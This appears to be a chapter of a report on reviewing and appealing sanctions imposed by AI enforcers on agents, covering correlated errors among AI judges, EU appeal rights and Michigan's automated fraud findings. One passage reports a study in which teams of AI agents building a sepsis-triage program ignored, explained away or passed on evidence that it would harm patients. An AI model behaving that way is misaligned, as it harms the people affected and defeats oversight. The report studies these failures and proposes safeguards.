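The measure is loose even for wrongful sanctions, because it counted a removal as correct if the agent had broken any norm at any point in the run. An agent that a rival framed for fraud would count as rightly removed if it had once broken some other norm. The accused agent also had no chance to answer the report.

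### What a second opinion is worth in the computing pool

Suppose the pool adds a reviewer that checks every flag before a fine takes effect. Without one, a compliant agent has a daily risk of wrongful sanction of 0.02, which gives a 64% chance of at least one in 50 days. If the reviewer upholds only 20% of false flags, the daily risk falls to 0.004 and the 50-day risk to 1 − 0.996^50, or 18%. If the reviewer shares most of the enforcer's errors and upholds 80%, the daily risk is 0.016 and the 50-day risk is still 55%.

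A reviewer will also wrongly drop some real violations. If it drops a tenth of them, the detection probability falls from 0.5 to 0.45, and the smallest fine that deters rises from 40 credits to 20/0.45, or about 44. The table compares the reviewers on this assumption. The last column covers a day when one agent overdraws and nine comply.

| Reviewer | Wrongful sanction within 50 days | Average wrongful loss per compliant agent per day (credits) | Share of sanctions that are wrongful |
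|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 0.80 | 26% |
| Upholds 20% of false flags | 18% | 0.18 | 7% |
| Upholds 80% of false flags | 55% | 0.71 | 24% |

The first reviewer is well worth the slightly higher fine. A second reviewer improves very little and may do harm, because members will trust a fine more if two agents approved it.

A reviewer can repeat the enforcer's errors because they share evidence or because they share a model. For example, if the enforcer relied on a faulty meter, a reviewer that reads only that meter will make the same mistake, whichever company built the reviewer. Reading the job log as well may reveal the fault, even to a reviewer that runs on the same model as the enforcer.

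### How often AI judges make the same mistakes

Measurements from 2025 and 2026 suggest that a second model is much less independent of the first than it looks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. The overlap was greater between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when different companies had made them.

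Researchers often express this overlap as a number of independent judges. If n judges have an average error correlation of r (0 when their mistakes are unrelated, 1 when they are identical), the panel is worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. Their average correlation was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 judges. When all nine agreed they were still wrong 9.1% of the time, although independent judges with the same accuracy would have been wrong in only about 0.02% of such cases. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. The best single model did about as well as the whole panel or better, so a pool might do better to pay for one good reviewer than for nine.

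Newer models are more accurate, but their remaining errors overlap even more. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two answers was better. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. On a set of safety questions, the correlation was 0.60.

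Choosing a reviewer from another company may therefore help less than a designer would hope. Kohli found that models from the same family were only slightly more alike than models from different families, and the most similar pair was Claude and Gemini. The gap was wider in *SynthAVE* (2026), where models checked product labels for online shops, with a correlation of 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families.

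These correlations give a rough idea of how a real reviewer might perform in the pool. Suppose the reviewer, like the enforcer, wrongly judges compliant agents guilty 2% of the time. The share of the enforcer's false flags that it upholds is then 0.02 + 0.98r, where r is the correlation between their errors. If their errors are unrelated, it upholds 2%. With Kohli's correlation of 0.39, it upholds 40%, and the 50-day risk of a wrongful sanction is 33%. With the 0.56 that Hossain and colleagues found, it upholds 57%, and the risk is 44%. A second leading model would therefore reduce the risk, but much less than an independent reviewer would. The correlations come from language tasks, so only a test on the pool's own logs could give reliable figures.

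A weaker model is more likely to make different mistakes from a stronger one, but it also makes more of them. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small open ones. But the small models were wrong about a third of the time, so a small reviewer would overturn about a third of a leading model's correct decisions. Whether a mixed panel helps depends on the task. A majority vote of the three leading models was more accurate than that of a mixed panel of eleven on the general questions (93.3% against 91.5%), but less accurate on the safety questions (68.0% against 71.3%).

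Asking a model to review its own decisions seems to make them worse. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026), a second pass by the same model did so for nearly every combination of model and prompt, though the loss was tiny for the stronger models.

A different model can also introduce its own errors. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) examines reviewers that look for defects in another model's work. It attributes 9.4% of their false alarms to the reviewer's own training, most often because the reviewer thought a feature or tool didn't exist. The reviewers rated more than half of all their false alarms as major or critical, so a high severity rating is weak evidence that a problem is real. A reviewer of sanctions should therefore be able to cancel or reduce a sanction, but not increase it or add charges.

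A low rate of disagreement doesn't show that the enforcer is accurate. According to *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026), a paper on content moderation, a misreading of policy can go unnoticed if the automated system, the second review and the audit all share it. Reviewers then reverse few decisions, and the audit shows high accuracy. Hossain and colleagues recommend measuring shared errors on a small set of cases with trusted answers. The pool's members could do this by running jobs whose true usage they know and counting how often the enforcer and the reviewer are wrong about the same ones.

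### Reviewers that leave it to somebody else

Review can fail even when the reviewer could have spotted the problem. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of nine on the same tasks. Each team had a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions required the program to catch at least 95% of cases and keep costs low, but the data made it impossible to do both.

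The teams' programs generally caught fewer cases than those of single agents. The gap in the share of cases caught was widest, at about 59 percentage points, for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the same model had the smallest gap, 3 points. A model's results on one task are therefore a poor guide to how a team of its copies will behave on another.

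Srinivasan and colleagues tried three forms of review: a separate reviewer for each programmer, programmers reviewing one another, and the manager reviewing everyone. No programmer could finish a piece of work until the reviewer approved it. None of the three reliably closed the gap, even when reviewers were prompted to consider the safety of the whole system.

Judging from the transcripts, responsibility seems to have been divided among too many agents. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data. When they discovered that it would harm patients, they more often ignored the problem, explained it away or left it to another agent. These differences accounted for most of the gap on the sepsis task, but the link was weaker on the news task.

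The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for safety, with authority to change any file, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements first. On the sepsis task, the share of cases caught was about 32 percentage points higher with this remedy than with the ordinary team. On the news task, the remedy brought all but one model to within a few points of a single agent's performance.

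These agents were cooperating to build software, and none of them could punish anyone, but an enforcer and its reviewer could easily develop the same habit. The enforcer might flag freely because it expects the reviewer to check, and the reviewer might approve because the enforcer has already looked. To prevent this, the pool's members could make the reviewer explicitly responsible for wrongful fines and let it open the job log and cancel a fine itself instead of sending comments back to the enforcer.

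### Fresh panels and hidden votes

In Johnson's protocol for a shared knowledge base, a trusted agent can dispute an entry that the community has accepted. A new panel then decides, without any of the original reviewers. The panel has to be larger than the minimum for a first review, and removing the entry takes a stronger vote than accepting it did. The agent that filed the dispute gains reputation if it succeeds and loses some if it fails. The protocol also limits how many disputes an agent can file in a given period, so that no agent can wear down an opponent with repeated challenges.

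The rule covers disputed entries, and applying it unchanged to sanctions would be a mistake. Its higher threshold makes the community's earlier decisions harder to overturn. If the earlier decision was a fine, an innocent agent would need an unusually strong vote to escape it. A review before the sanction takes effect should start from no sanction and require the stronger vote to impose one.

New panel members also add little if they run on the same model as the old ones. Johnson accepts that such reviewers share blind spots and hopes open participation will bring in different models, but the protocol doesn't require them.

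Panel members can also lose their independence by copying one another. Johnson's protocol keeps votes hidden until voting ends, and in the simulations this helped more than any other feature. With moderate numbers of bad agents, 82.6% of the accepted entries were good when votes were hidden and 74.4% when they were visible. The size of this effect depends on Johnson's assumptions, because a tenth of the simulated agents were simple programs written to agree with the most reputable voter. The simulations didn't measure what the fresh panels contributed, and no agent reached the limit on disputes.

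Hiding votes takes almost no effort, so it is worth copying even on this evidence. The pool's reviewer could read the rule, the meter and the job log, then record its own verdict before it learns what the enforcer decided.

Some breaches are too urgent to wait for a panel. Johnson lets any agent file an urgent report about, for example, leaked personal data. A designated reviewer quickly assesses the report, the system hides the entry if the report looks credible, and a full review follows. The reporter loses more reputation for an unfounded urgent report than for an ordinary failed dispute. The pool could treat emergency pauses the same way, lifting each one automatically unless a reviewer confirms it within an hour.

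## Appeal to a human: what it requires and how often it corrects errors

A second agent may make the same mistakes as the enforcer, and it can decide without hearing from the accused. An appeal lets the sanctioned party or its operator ask someone else, who has the power to reverse the sanction, to reconsider it. Unlike a check on every case, an appeal helps only those who learn of the sanction and contest it.

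### The parts of an appeal

Suppose the computing pool's enforcer fines an agent 40 credits for a reading of 108 units, but the meter counted one job's memory twice. To get the credits back, the operator first has to hear about the fine, and a line in a log that nobody reads isn't enough. The notice also has to give reasons specific enough to answer. An operator can't respond to "policy violation", but it can work out which jobs to check from "108 units on Tuesday, limit 100". The operator then needs the evidence, in this case the meter reading and the job log, because only comparing the two would reveal the double counting.

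The person who decides the appeal shouldn't be the one who imposed the fine, a rule that Valencia's water court also follows. The operator's deadline to appeal has to leave enough time to notice the fine and look into it, and the reviewer's deadline has to be early enough that the decision still matters.

The reviewer must be able to undo every effect of the sanction. If the reviewer refunds the 40 credits but leaves the flag on the agent's record, the next flag will still escalate the sanction to exclusion. If nobody corrects the meter, tonight's job will produce another flag.

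It is harder to decide whether the sanction should apply during the appeal. An agent that wins its appeal a week after a one-day exclusion has gained little, but if every appeal suspends the sanction, guilty agents will appeal just to delay it. The pool can mostly avoid this choice. It can hold a disputed fine in a separate account until the reviewer decides, and it can let an excluded agent keep working but have the meter cut it off at 100 units so that it can't overdraw. Deleting data should always wait until the time for appeals has passed.

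The members also have to decide what happens when one side doesn't respond. The enforcer bears the burden of proof, so if it can't produce the job log in time, the fine should lapse. Michigan's unemployment agency used nearly the opposite rule and treated an unanswered questionnaire as grounds for a finding of fraud.

### Human review in European law

Three EU laws give people some right to a human decision, and they bring the human in at different points.

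Article 22 of the GDPR gives individuals a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. A company that relies on a contract or on consent may automate the initial decision, but Article 22(3) requires it to at least let the person obtain human intervention on request, put their point of view and contest the decision.

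An enforcer that only recommends sanctions may still fall under the rule on "solely" automated decisions. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score was itself an automated decision where a lender drew strongly on the score.

The European Commission has proposed amending Article 22 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, describes the proposal as moving away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The proposal was still pending in July 2026.

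Under Article 17 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), in the text that the Council of the European Union published in 2022, an online platform that removes a post or suspends an account has to send the user a statement of reasons by the time the restriction begins. The statement must include the facts the platform relied on, the rule it applied, any use of automated means and how to challenge the decision. Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge. The platform has to reverse its decision if the complaint shows that the user broke no rule, or that the user's conduct "does not warrant the measure taken", so users can also challenge a sanction for being too severe.

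Article 20(6) requires platforms to decide complaints under the supervision of qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means". It covers complaints but not the original sanctions, and it doesn't clearly require a person to read each complaint. A platform might argue that it complies if one employee oversees a model's decisions on thousands of complaints. The users who told the Oversight Board that no human seemed to be involved in their appeals would have had trouble distinguishing that arrangement from a fully automated one.

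If the complaint fails, the user can take the dispute to a certified outside body under Article 21. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in very complex disputes, but its decision doesn't bind the platform.

The EU's Platform Work Directive, published on EUR-Lex, covers people who find work through apps such as Uber and Deliveroo. Under Article 10(5), even the initial decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account "shall be taken by a human being". The people who oversee the automated systems must have the competence and authority to override them, and the platform may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so. Workers must get written reasons by the day the decision takes effect, and a contact person to discuss the facts with. If they ask for a review, the platform has two weeks to reply in writing. If the platform has infringed a worker's rights, it must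 correct the decision or, if that is impossible, pay compensation. It must also take steps to prevent similar decisions, if necessary by changing the system or switching it off.

The directive's deadline for correcting a decision has a drafting problem. Read literally, it gives the platform two weeks from the decision's adoption, which can run out before the worker has asked for a review.

A bigger problem is that most countries haven't put the directive into national law, and until they do, workers generally can't enforce it against a private company. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia had fully complied by the deadline of 2 December 2026, according to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026). Eight countries, including Germany, hadn't published a draft by late November, according to Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026).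 The Commission can take late governments to court, and in 2025 the court fined Germany €34 million for its delay with a different directive.

None of these provisions requires a platform to lift a sanction while the review is under way.

### Who appeals for an AI agent

All these rights belong to people or organisations. The GDPR protects individuals, the DSA protects the people and companies that use a platform, and the Platform Work Directive protects people who work through one. An AI agent therefore has no standing of its own, though its operator may. If a company's AI sales agent loses its account on an online marketplace, the company can complain under the DSA but has no rights under Article 22 of the GDPR. A freelance translator who uses an agent to do app-based work would probably keep the directive's protection, because the account belongs to the translator.

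The DSA's duty to give reasons has two gaps that matter for agents. The duty applies only if the platform has the user's contact details, so an operator who hides, as MJ Rathbun's did at first, may never receive reasons. It also doesn't cover "deceptive high-volume commercial content". A platform could mistake an agent that posts hundreds of honest advertisements for a spammer, and its operator may then get no explanation.

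A private pool can write its own rules and let agents appeal directly. An agent can respond within seconds and identify the job it was running, whereas an operator may not think 40 credits are worth its time. But some agents no longer exist when the notice arrives, and a language model can write a convincing excuse whether or not it is true. A sensible compromise is to let the agent file the appeal with the job log attached, then give the operator a week to confirm the appeal. The operator is then responsible for any false statement, and the reviewer relies more on the log than on the agent's account.

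How agents would use a right to appeal is an open question. Neither Ye and Steinhardt's agents nor Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' firms could appeal. The evidence on how often appeals correct errors comes from appeals made by people.

### What a reversal rate measures

Appeals Centre Europe is one of the outside bodies certified under the DSA. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) gives detailed figures on disputes about Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube, Threads and Pinterest from April 2025 to March 2026. Users submit a form for free, and the centre asks the platform for the disputed content. If the platform sends it, the centre's staff judge whether the platform followed its own rules, taking human rights into account. If the content doesn't arrive within 30 days, the centre may rule for the user by default.

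The centre received more than 24,000 disputes, of which about 12,400 were eligible, and took 65 days on average to reach a decision. It reviewed the content in 2,907 cases and overturned the platform's decision in 59% of them.

| What the user disputed | Cases reviewed with the content | Platform overturned |
|---|---|---|
| The platform left harmful content up | More than 2,100 | 63% |
| The platform removed the user's content | Nearly 600 | 52% |
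| The platform suspended the user's account | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

The overall figure of 59% mostly reflects platforms' failure to enforce their rules, because nearly three-quarters of the reviewed cases concerned content they had left up. Only the other two rows are relevant to over-punishment, and the figure for suspensions, the most severe sanction in the table, is based on very few cases.

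The centre also made 7,378 default decisions in favour of users. Counting these as reversals would raise the rate from 59% to 88%, but a default shows only that the platform sent nothing. For the centre's previous report, TechBuzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes* gives a rate of more than three-quarters and explains that it includes defaults. The short summary in MLex's *Most content-moderation decisions were overturned by EU appeals body, report finds* (2025) gives the same figure without that explanation.

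Even a reversal rate based only on reviewed cases can differ from the enforcer's error rate, because the people who appeal are not a random sample of those sanctioned. Suppose the enforcer in a much larger computing pool imposes 1,000 sanctions, of which 260 are wrongful, the same 26% as in the small pool. If 30% of the wrongly sanctioned appeal and 80% of those appeals succeed, while 5% of the guilty appeal and 10% of those appeals succeed, the reviewer hears 115 appeals and reverses 66 of them, or 57%. If 30% of the guilty appeal instead, the reviewer hears 300 appeals and reverses 28%, about half the earlier rate, although the enforcer's error rate is still 26%.

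The reversal rate can reflect how reviewers decide as well as how often the enforcer is wrong. It can be low because reviewers rarely disagree with the enforcer, or high because they demand more proof. Measuring the error rate requires checking a random sample of all sanctions, appealed or not, against good evidence.

In both versions of the example, most wrongful sanctions stand. Of every 100 wrongly sanctioned parties, 30 appeal and 24 win, so 76% of the wrongful sanctions remain. Perfect reviewers would lower this only to 70%, because the other 70 parties never appealed. Doubling the share who appeal, with the same imperfect reviewers, would lower it to 52%. Clear notices and an easy appeal form would therefore help the pool more than better reviewers would.

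Appeals Centre Europe could seldom review account suspensions because platforms supplied the relevant content in fewer than 3% of the more than 5,000 eligible disputes. Platforms sometimes said they couldn't find the content, or sent only the text of the user's profile. A default ruling doesn't bind the platform, and the centre doesn't get consistent data on whether platforms carry out its decisions.

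Some users did get a remedy. In December 2025, a Czech photographer disputed Facebook's removal of an artistic nude that complied with the rules, and Meta restored the picture in March 2026. A three-month wait, though bearable for one photograph, could ruin a business that has lost its account. The centre wouldn't have heard a case like Athenia Rodney's because it doesn't accept disputes about hacked accounts or child sexual abuse material.

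### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Michigan later re-examined tens of thousands of automated sanctions that nobody had appealed, so its records show how many errors an appeal system can miss.

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched software called MiDAS (Michigan Integrated Data Automated System). According to an opinion of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, MiDAS searched for discrepancies in claimants' records, sent out questionnaires, used fixed logic to decide whether claimants had committed fraud, and then collected the money by intercepting tax refunds and garnishing wages.

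A claimant whose record didn't match an employer's had ten days to answer a multiple-choice questionnaire. Certain answers, or no answer, led to an automatic finding of fraud, according to a federal appeals court's 2023 ruling in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*. One question, quoted in an earlier opinion of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, was whether the claimant had intentionally given false information to get benefits. A person found to have committed fraud had to repay the benefits with interest, plus a penalty of up to four times the benefits.

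One common mistake came from the wage data. In a hypothetical case, a woman earns $1,300 a week for five weeks, loses her job, and claims $300 a week in benefits for the other eight weeks of the quarter. Her employer reports wages of $6,500 for the quarter. If the agency spreads that sum evenly over 13 weeks, she seems to have earned $500 in every week she claimed benefits. The agency could then demand repayment of the $2,400 in benefits and a penalty of $9,600.

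She could protest to the agency within 30 days, go to an administrative law judge, ask that judge for a rehearing, appeal to a state commission and finally go to court. But the questionnaires didn't make clear that the agency suspected fraud, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*. All four remaining plaintiffs in that lawsuit had stopped receiving benefits before the agency flagged them, so they had less reason to expect letters from it. The money was taken months or years later, after the 30 days had passed. People who then called the collections department about an appeal had to hang up and dial another number, and the department's head had no power to stop a collection.

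Some people may never have received the notice. In *Scott v Department of Labor and Economic Opportunity/Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2023), the Michigan Court of Appeals held that the evidence didn't support an administrative law judge's finding that Lillian Scott had received the notice.

The agency switched off automatic fraud decisions in August 2015, after staff warned that the system was finding fraud too often. The next month, the US Department of Labor told the agency that an automated system may not make fraud findings and that claimants must first have a chance to rebut them.

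The state then reviewed the findings from those two years. According to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), people had appealed in only 4,955 cases, or 7%, and had not appealed in the other 62,784.

| Decisions | Number of cases | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud findings that claimants appealed (state audit, 2016) | Not given | 92% |
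| Unappealed findings made by the computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Unappealed findings where an investigator was also involved | 22,589 | 44% |
| All agency decisions that went to a judge in the year to September 2016 | Not given | 41% (reversed or modified) |

The 92% is the share of appeals that succeeded, though its source, Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017), calls it the system's error rate. As an estimate of errors, it was a little high for findings made by the computer alone and more than twice the actual rate for findings that an investigator had also handled. Michigan Public (2016) reported a similar figure, 93%, from the first part of the state's review.

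The final review reversed about 44,000 unappealed findings, or 70%. Even if all 4,955 appeals had succeeded, they would have corrected only about 10% of the wrongful findings. The other 90% stood until the state reviewed them itself. In the illustration with 1,000 sanctions, 76% of the errors survived. The result in Michigan was worse because so few people appealed, though those who did nearly always won.

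In most of the reversed Michigan cases, people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but hadn't meant to cheat. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) adds that the agency reversed findings based on averaged wages unless the employer supplied a week-by-week breakdown, which many employers were slow to do. Some of the people cleared may have worked while claiming, but the sanction was still wrong because the agency had punished them for a fraud it couldn't prove.

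Repaying and compensating people took about nine years. The state began refunding $20.8 million in 2017 and settled a class action for $20 million in 2022, according to Bridge Michigan. In July 2024 it was still waiting for signed forms from 377 people who might qualify, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Claimants in Bauserman case against UIA must return signed release* (2024). Although hardly anyone used the agency's appeal procedure, it helped two of the agency's supervisors win immunity from the four plaintiffs' claims. The federal appeals court noted that the agency had sent each plaintiff notices and offered several levels of appeal before taking any money, but it did not decide whether the notices were good enough.

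### Which limit would have caught what

The other limits would have caught different parts of the Michigan failure. A proportionality test would have helped people who were overpaid through an honest mistake, because if the aim is to recover public money, asking for it back is milder than adding a fourfold penalty and usually enough. The test would have helped the woman in the example less, because an enforcer that treats her as having earned $500 a week while claiming benefits will also treat her as having lied.

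If a severity cap had limited any penalty the computer imposed on its own to the amount of the overpayment, she would have faced a demand for $4,800 instead of $12,000. But the cap would not have reduced the number of people who received wrongful demands.

With an escalation ladder, the agency would have started with a letter or a phone call and tried again if she didn't respond. This would probably have cleared a good number of people. Among the reviewed cases with some staff involvement, 15% of the reversals came about because the agency contacted the claimant and learned something new. But a ladder that escalated with each new flag would have failed anyone whose wages the agency averaged quarter after quarter, because one repeated mistake would have looked like persistent fraud.

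A second agent that saw only the quarterly total would have made the same mistake as the first. A rule requiring weekly wage figures before any finding of fraud would have been more useful. Averaged wages accounted for 72% of the reversals in that part of the review, or nearly 5,000 of the 6,872 findings that the agency had overturned by May 2017. More than a sympathetic judge, the people affected needed an official to notice the pattern and stop the practice. An appeal system that treats each case separately has no good way to make that happen, which is why the Platform Work Directive's duty to change a faulty system is valuable.

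### Reviewers who defer to the machine

A common objection to human review is that the human will approve whatever the software has decided. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid missed problems it failed to mention. They also followed its wrong advice when instruments they knew to be fully reliable contradicted it.

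People also struggle to judge when to trust an algorithm. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked people to make predictions about criminal defendants and loan applicants with the help of a risk score. Participants couldn't tell how accurate the score or their own predictions were, and they didn't rely on the score more when it performed better.

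But it isn't clear that people defer more to machines than to human experts. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, reports three Dutch experiments, one of them with 1,345 civil servants, that compared advice from an algorithm with the same advice from a human expert. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm. A recent scandal over an algorithm used in childcare benefits may have made the civil servants more cautious. But if people defer to any confident recommendation, replacing the AI enforcer with a human one wouldn't solve the problem.

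Michigan's figures are consistent with a mixed view of human involvement. The state later reversed 44% of the findings that an investigator had handled, compared with 85% of those the computer had made alone. Investigators may have filtered out many errors, or the agency may have sent them different kinds of cases. Either way, investigators had handled about 9,900 of the findings that the state later reversed.

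Hiding the enforcer's verdict and mixing in test cases with known answers, as suggested for a second AI agent, should also help with human reviewers. Human reviewers also need job security, because a reviewer who could be fired for overruling the system too often will learn not to. The Platform Work Directive protects such staff from dismissal for this reason.

### More appeals than people can hear

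An AI enforcer can impose sanctions faster than any human staff could review them. A computing service with a million compliant agents and the pool's false positive rate of 0.02 per agent per day would produce 20,000 false flags a day. If every flag brought a fine and 30% of those fined appealed, reviewers would face 6,000 appeals a day from compliant agents alone. At ten minutes each, those appeals would take 1,000 hours, or 125 people working eight-hour days.

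The other limits reduce this number. Under the pool's escalation ladder, only about 18% of false flags would involve an agent that already had a current warning, so the service would impose roughly 3,700 wrongful fines and exclusions a day instead of 20,000. At the same appeal rate, 23 people could handle the appeals. The service could also have a second AI agent review disputed warnings and small fines, and keep human reviewers for exclusions and for appeals against the second agent's decisions.

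Grouping similar appeals would save even more time. If 500 operators complain that the meter double-counts memory, one engineer can test the claim, and the service can then refund everyone affected, including those who never appealed. Most wrongly sanctioned parties never appeal, and an appeal system can reach them only through this kind of general correction.

If the service still can't review its sanctions in time, it is imposing more than it can justify. It could then require more evidence for a flag or use milder sanctions. Having to pay for its mistakes would give it a reason to do so. Under the DSA, a platform that loses a dispute before an outside body pays that body's fees and the user's reasonable expenses.

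### Frivolous appeals

An AI agent can write an appeal with almost no effort, so a guilty agent has little reason not to appeal. Appeal systems need some protection against these appeals, but it has to deter guilty agents much more than innocent ones.

A refundable deposit discourages frivolous appeals fairly well without deterring innocent agents, because the innocent expect to get it back. Suppose a guilty agent wins 10% of its appeals, an innocent one wins 80%, and the fine in dispute is 40 credits. An agent that loses its appeal also loses its deposit, d. On average, a guilty agent gains 0.1 × 40 − 0.9d by appealing, which is negative if d is above about 4.4 credits. An innocent agent gains 0.8 × 40 − 0.2d, which is positive as long as d is below 160 credits. A deposit of 5 credits would make frivolous appeals unprofitable and cost an innocent agent 1 credit on average.

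The calculation leaves out agents that have no credits left, perhaps because the enforcer has just fined them. It also depends on accurate reviewers. If reviewers usually side with the enforcer, an innocent agent's chance of winning falls towards that of a guilty agent, and the deposit deters both alike.

The DSA makes appeals free or nearly free and deals with abuse afterwards. If someone frequently submits manifestly unfounded complaints, Article 23 requires the platform to warn them and then stop processing their complaints for a reasonable period. Before stopping, the platform has to consider how many unfounded complaints the person made, what share of their total complaints these were, how serious the misuse was and, where possible, what the person intended. The share matters for AI agents because an operator with 10,000 agents will lose more appeals than an operator with ten, even if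 both are equally honest.

The word "manifestly" also matters because an honest agent with a faulty meter may lose repeated appeals if the reviewer trusts the same meter. If every lost appeal counted against the agent, the pool would soon ignore the only agent that could have reported the fault.
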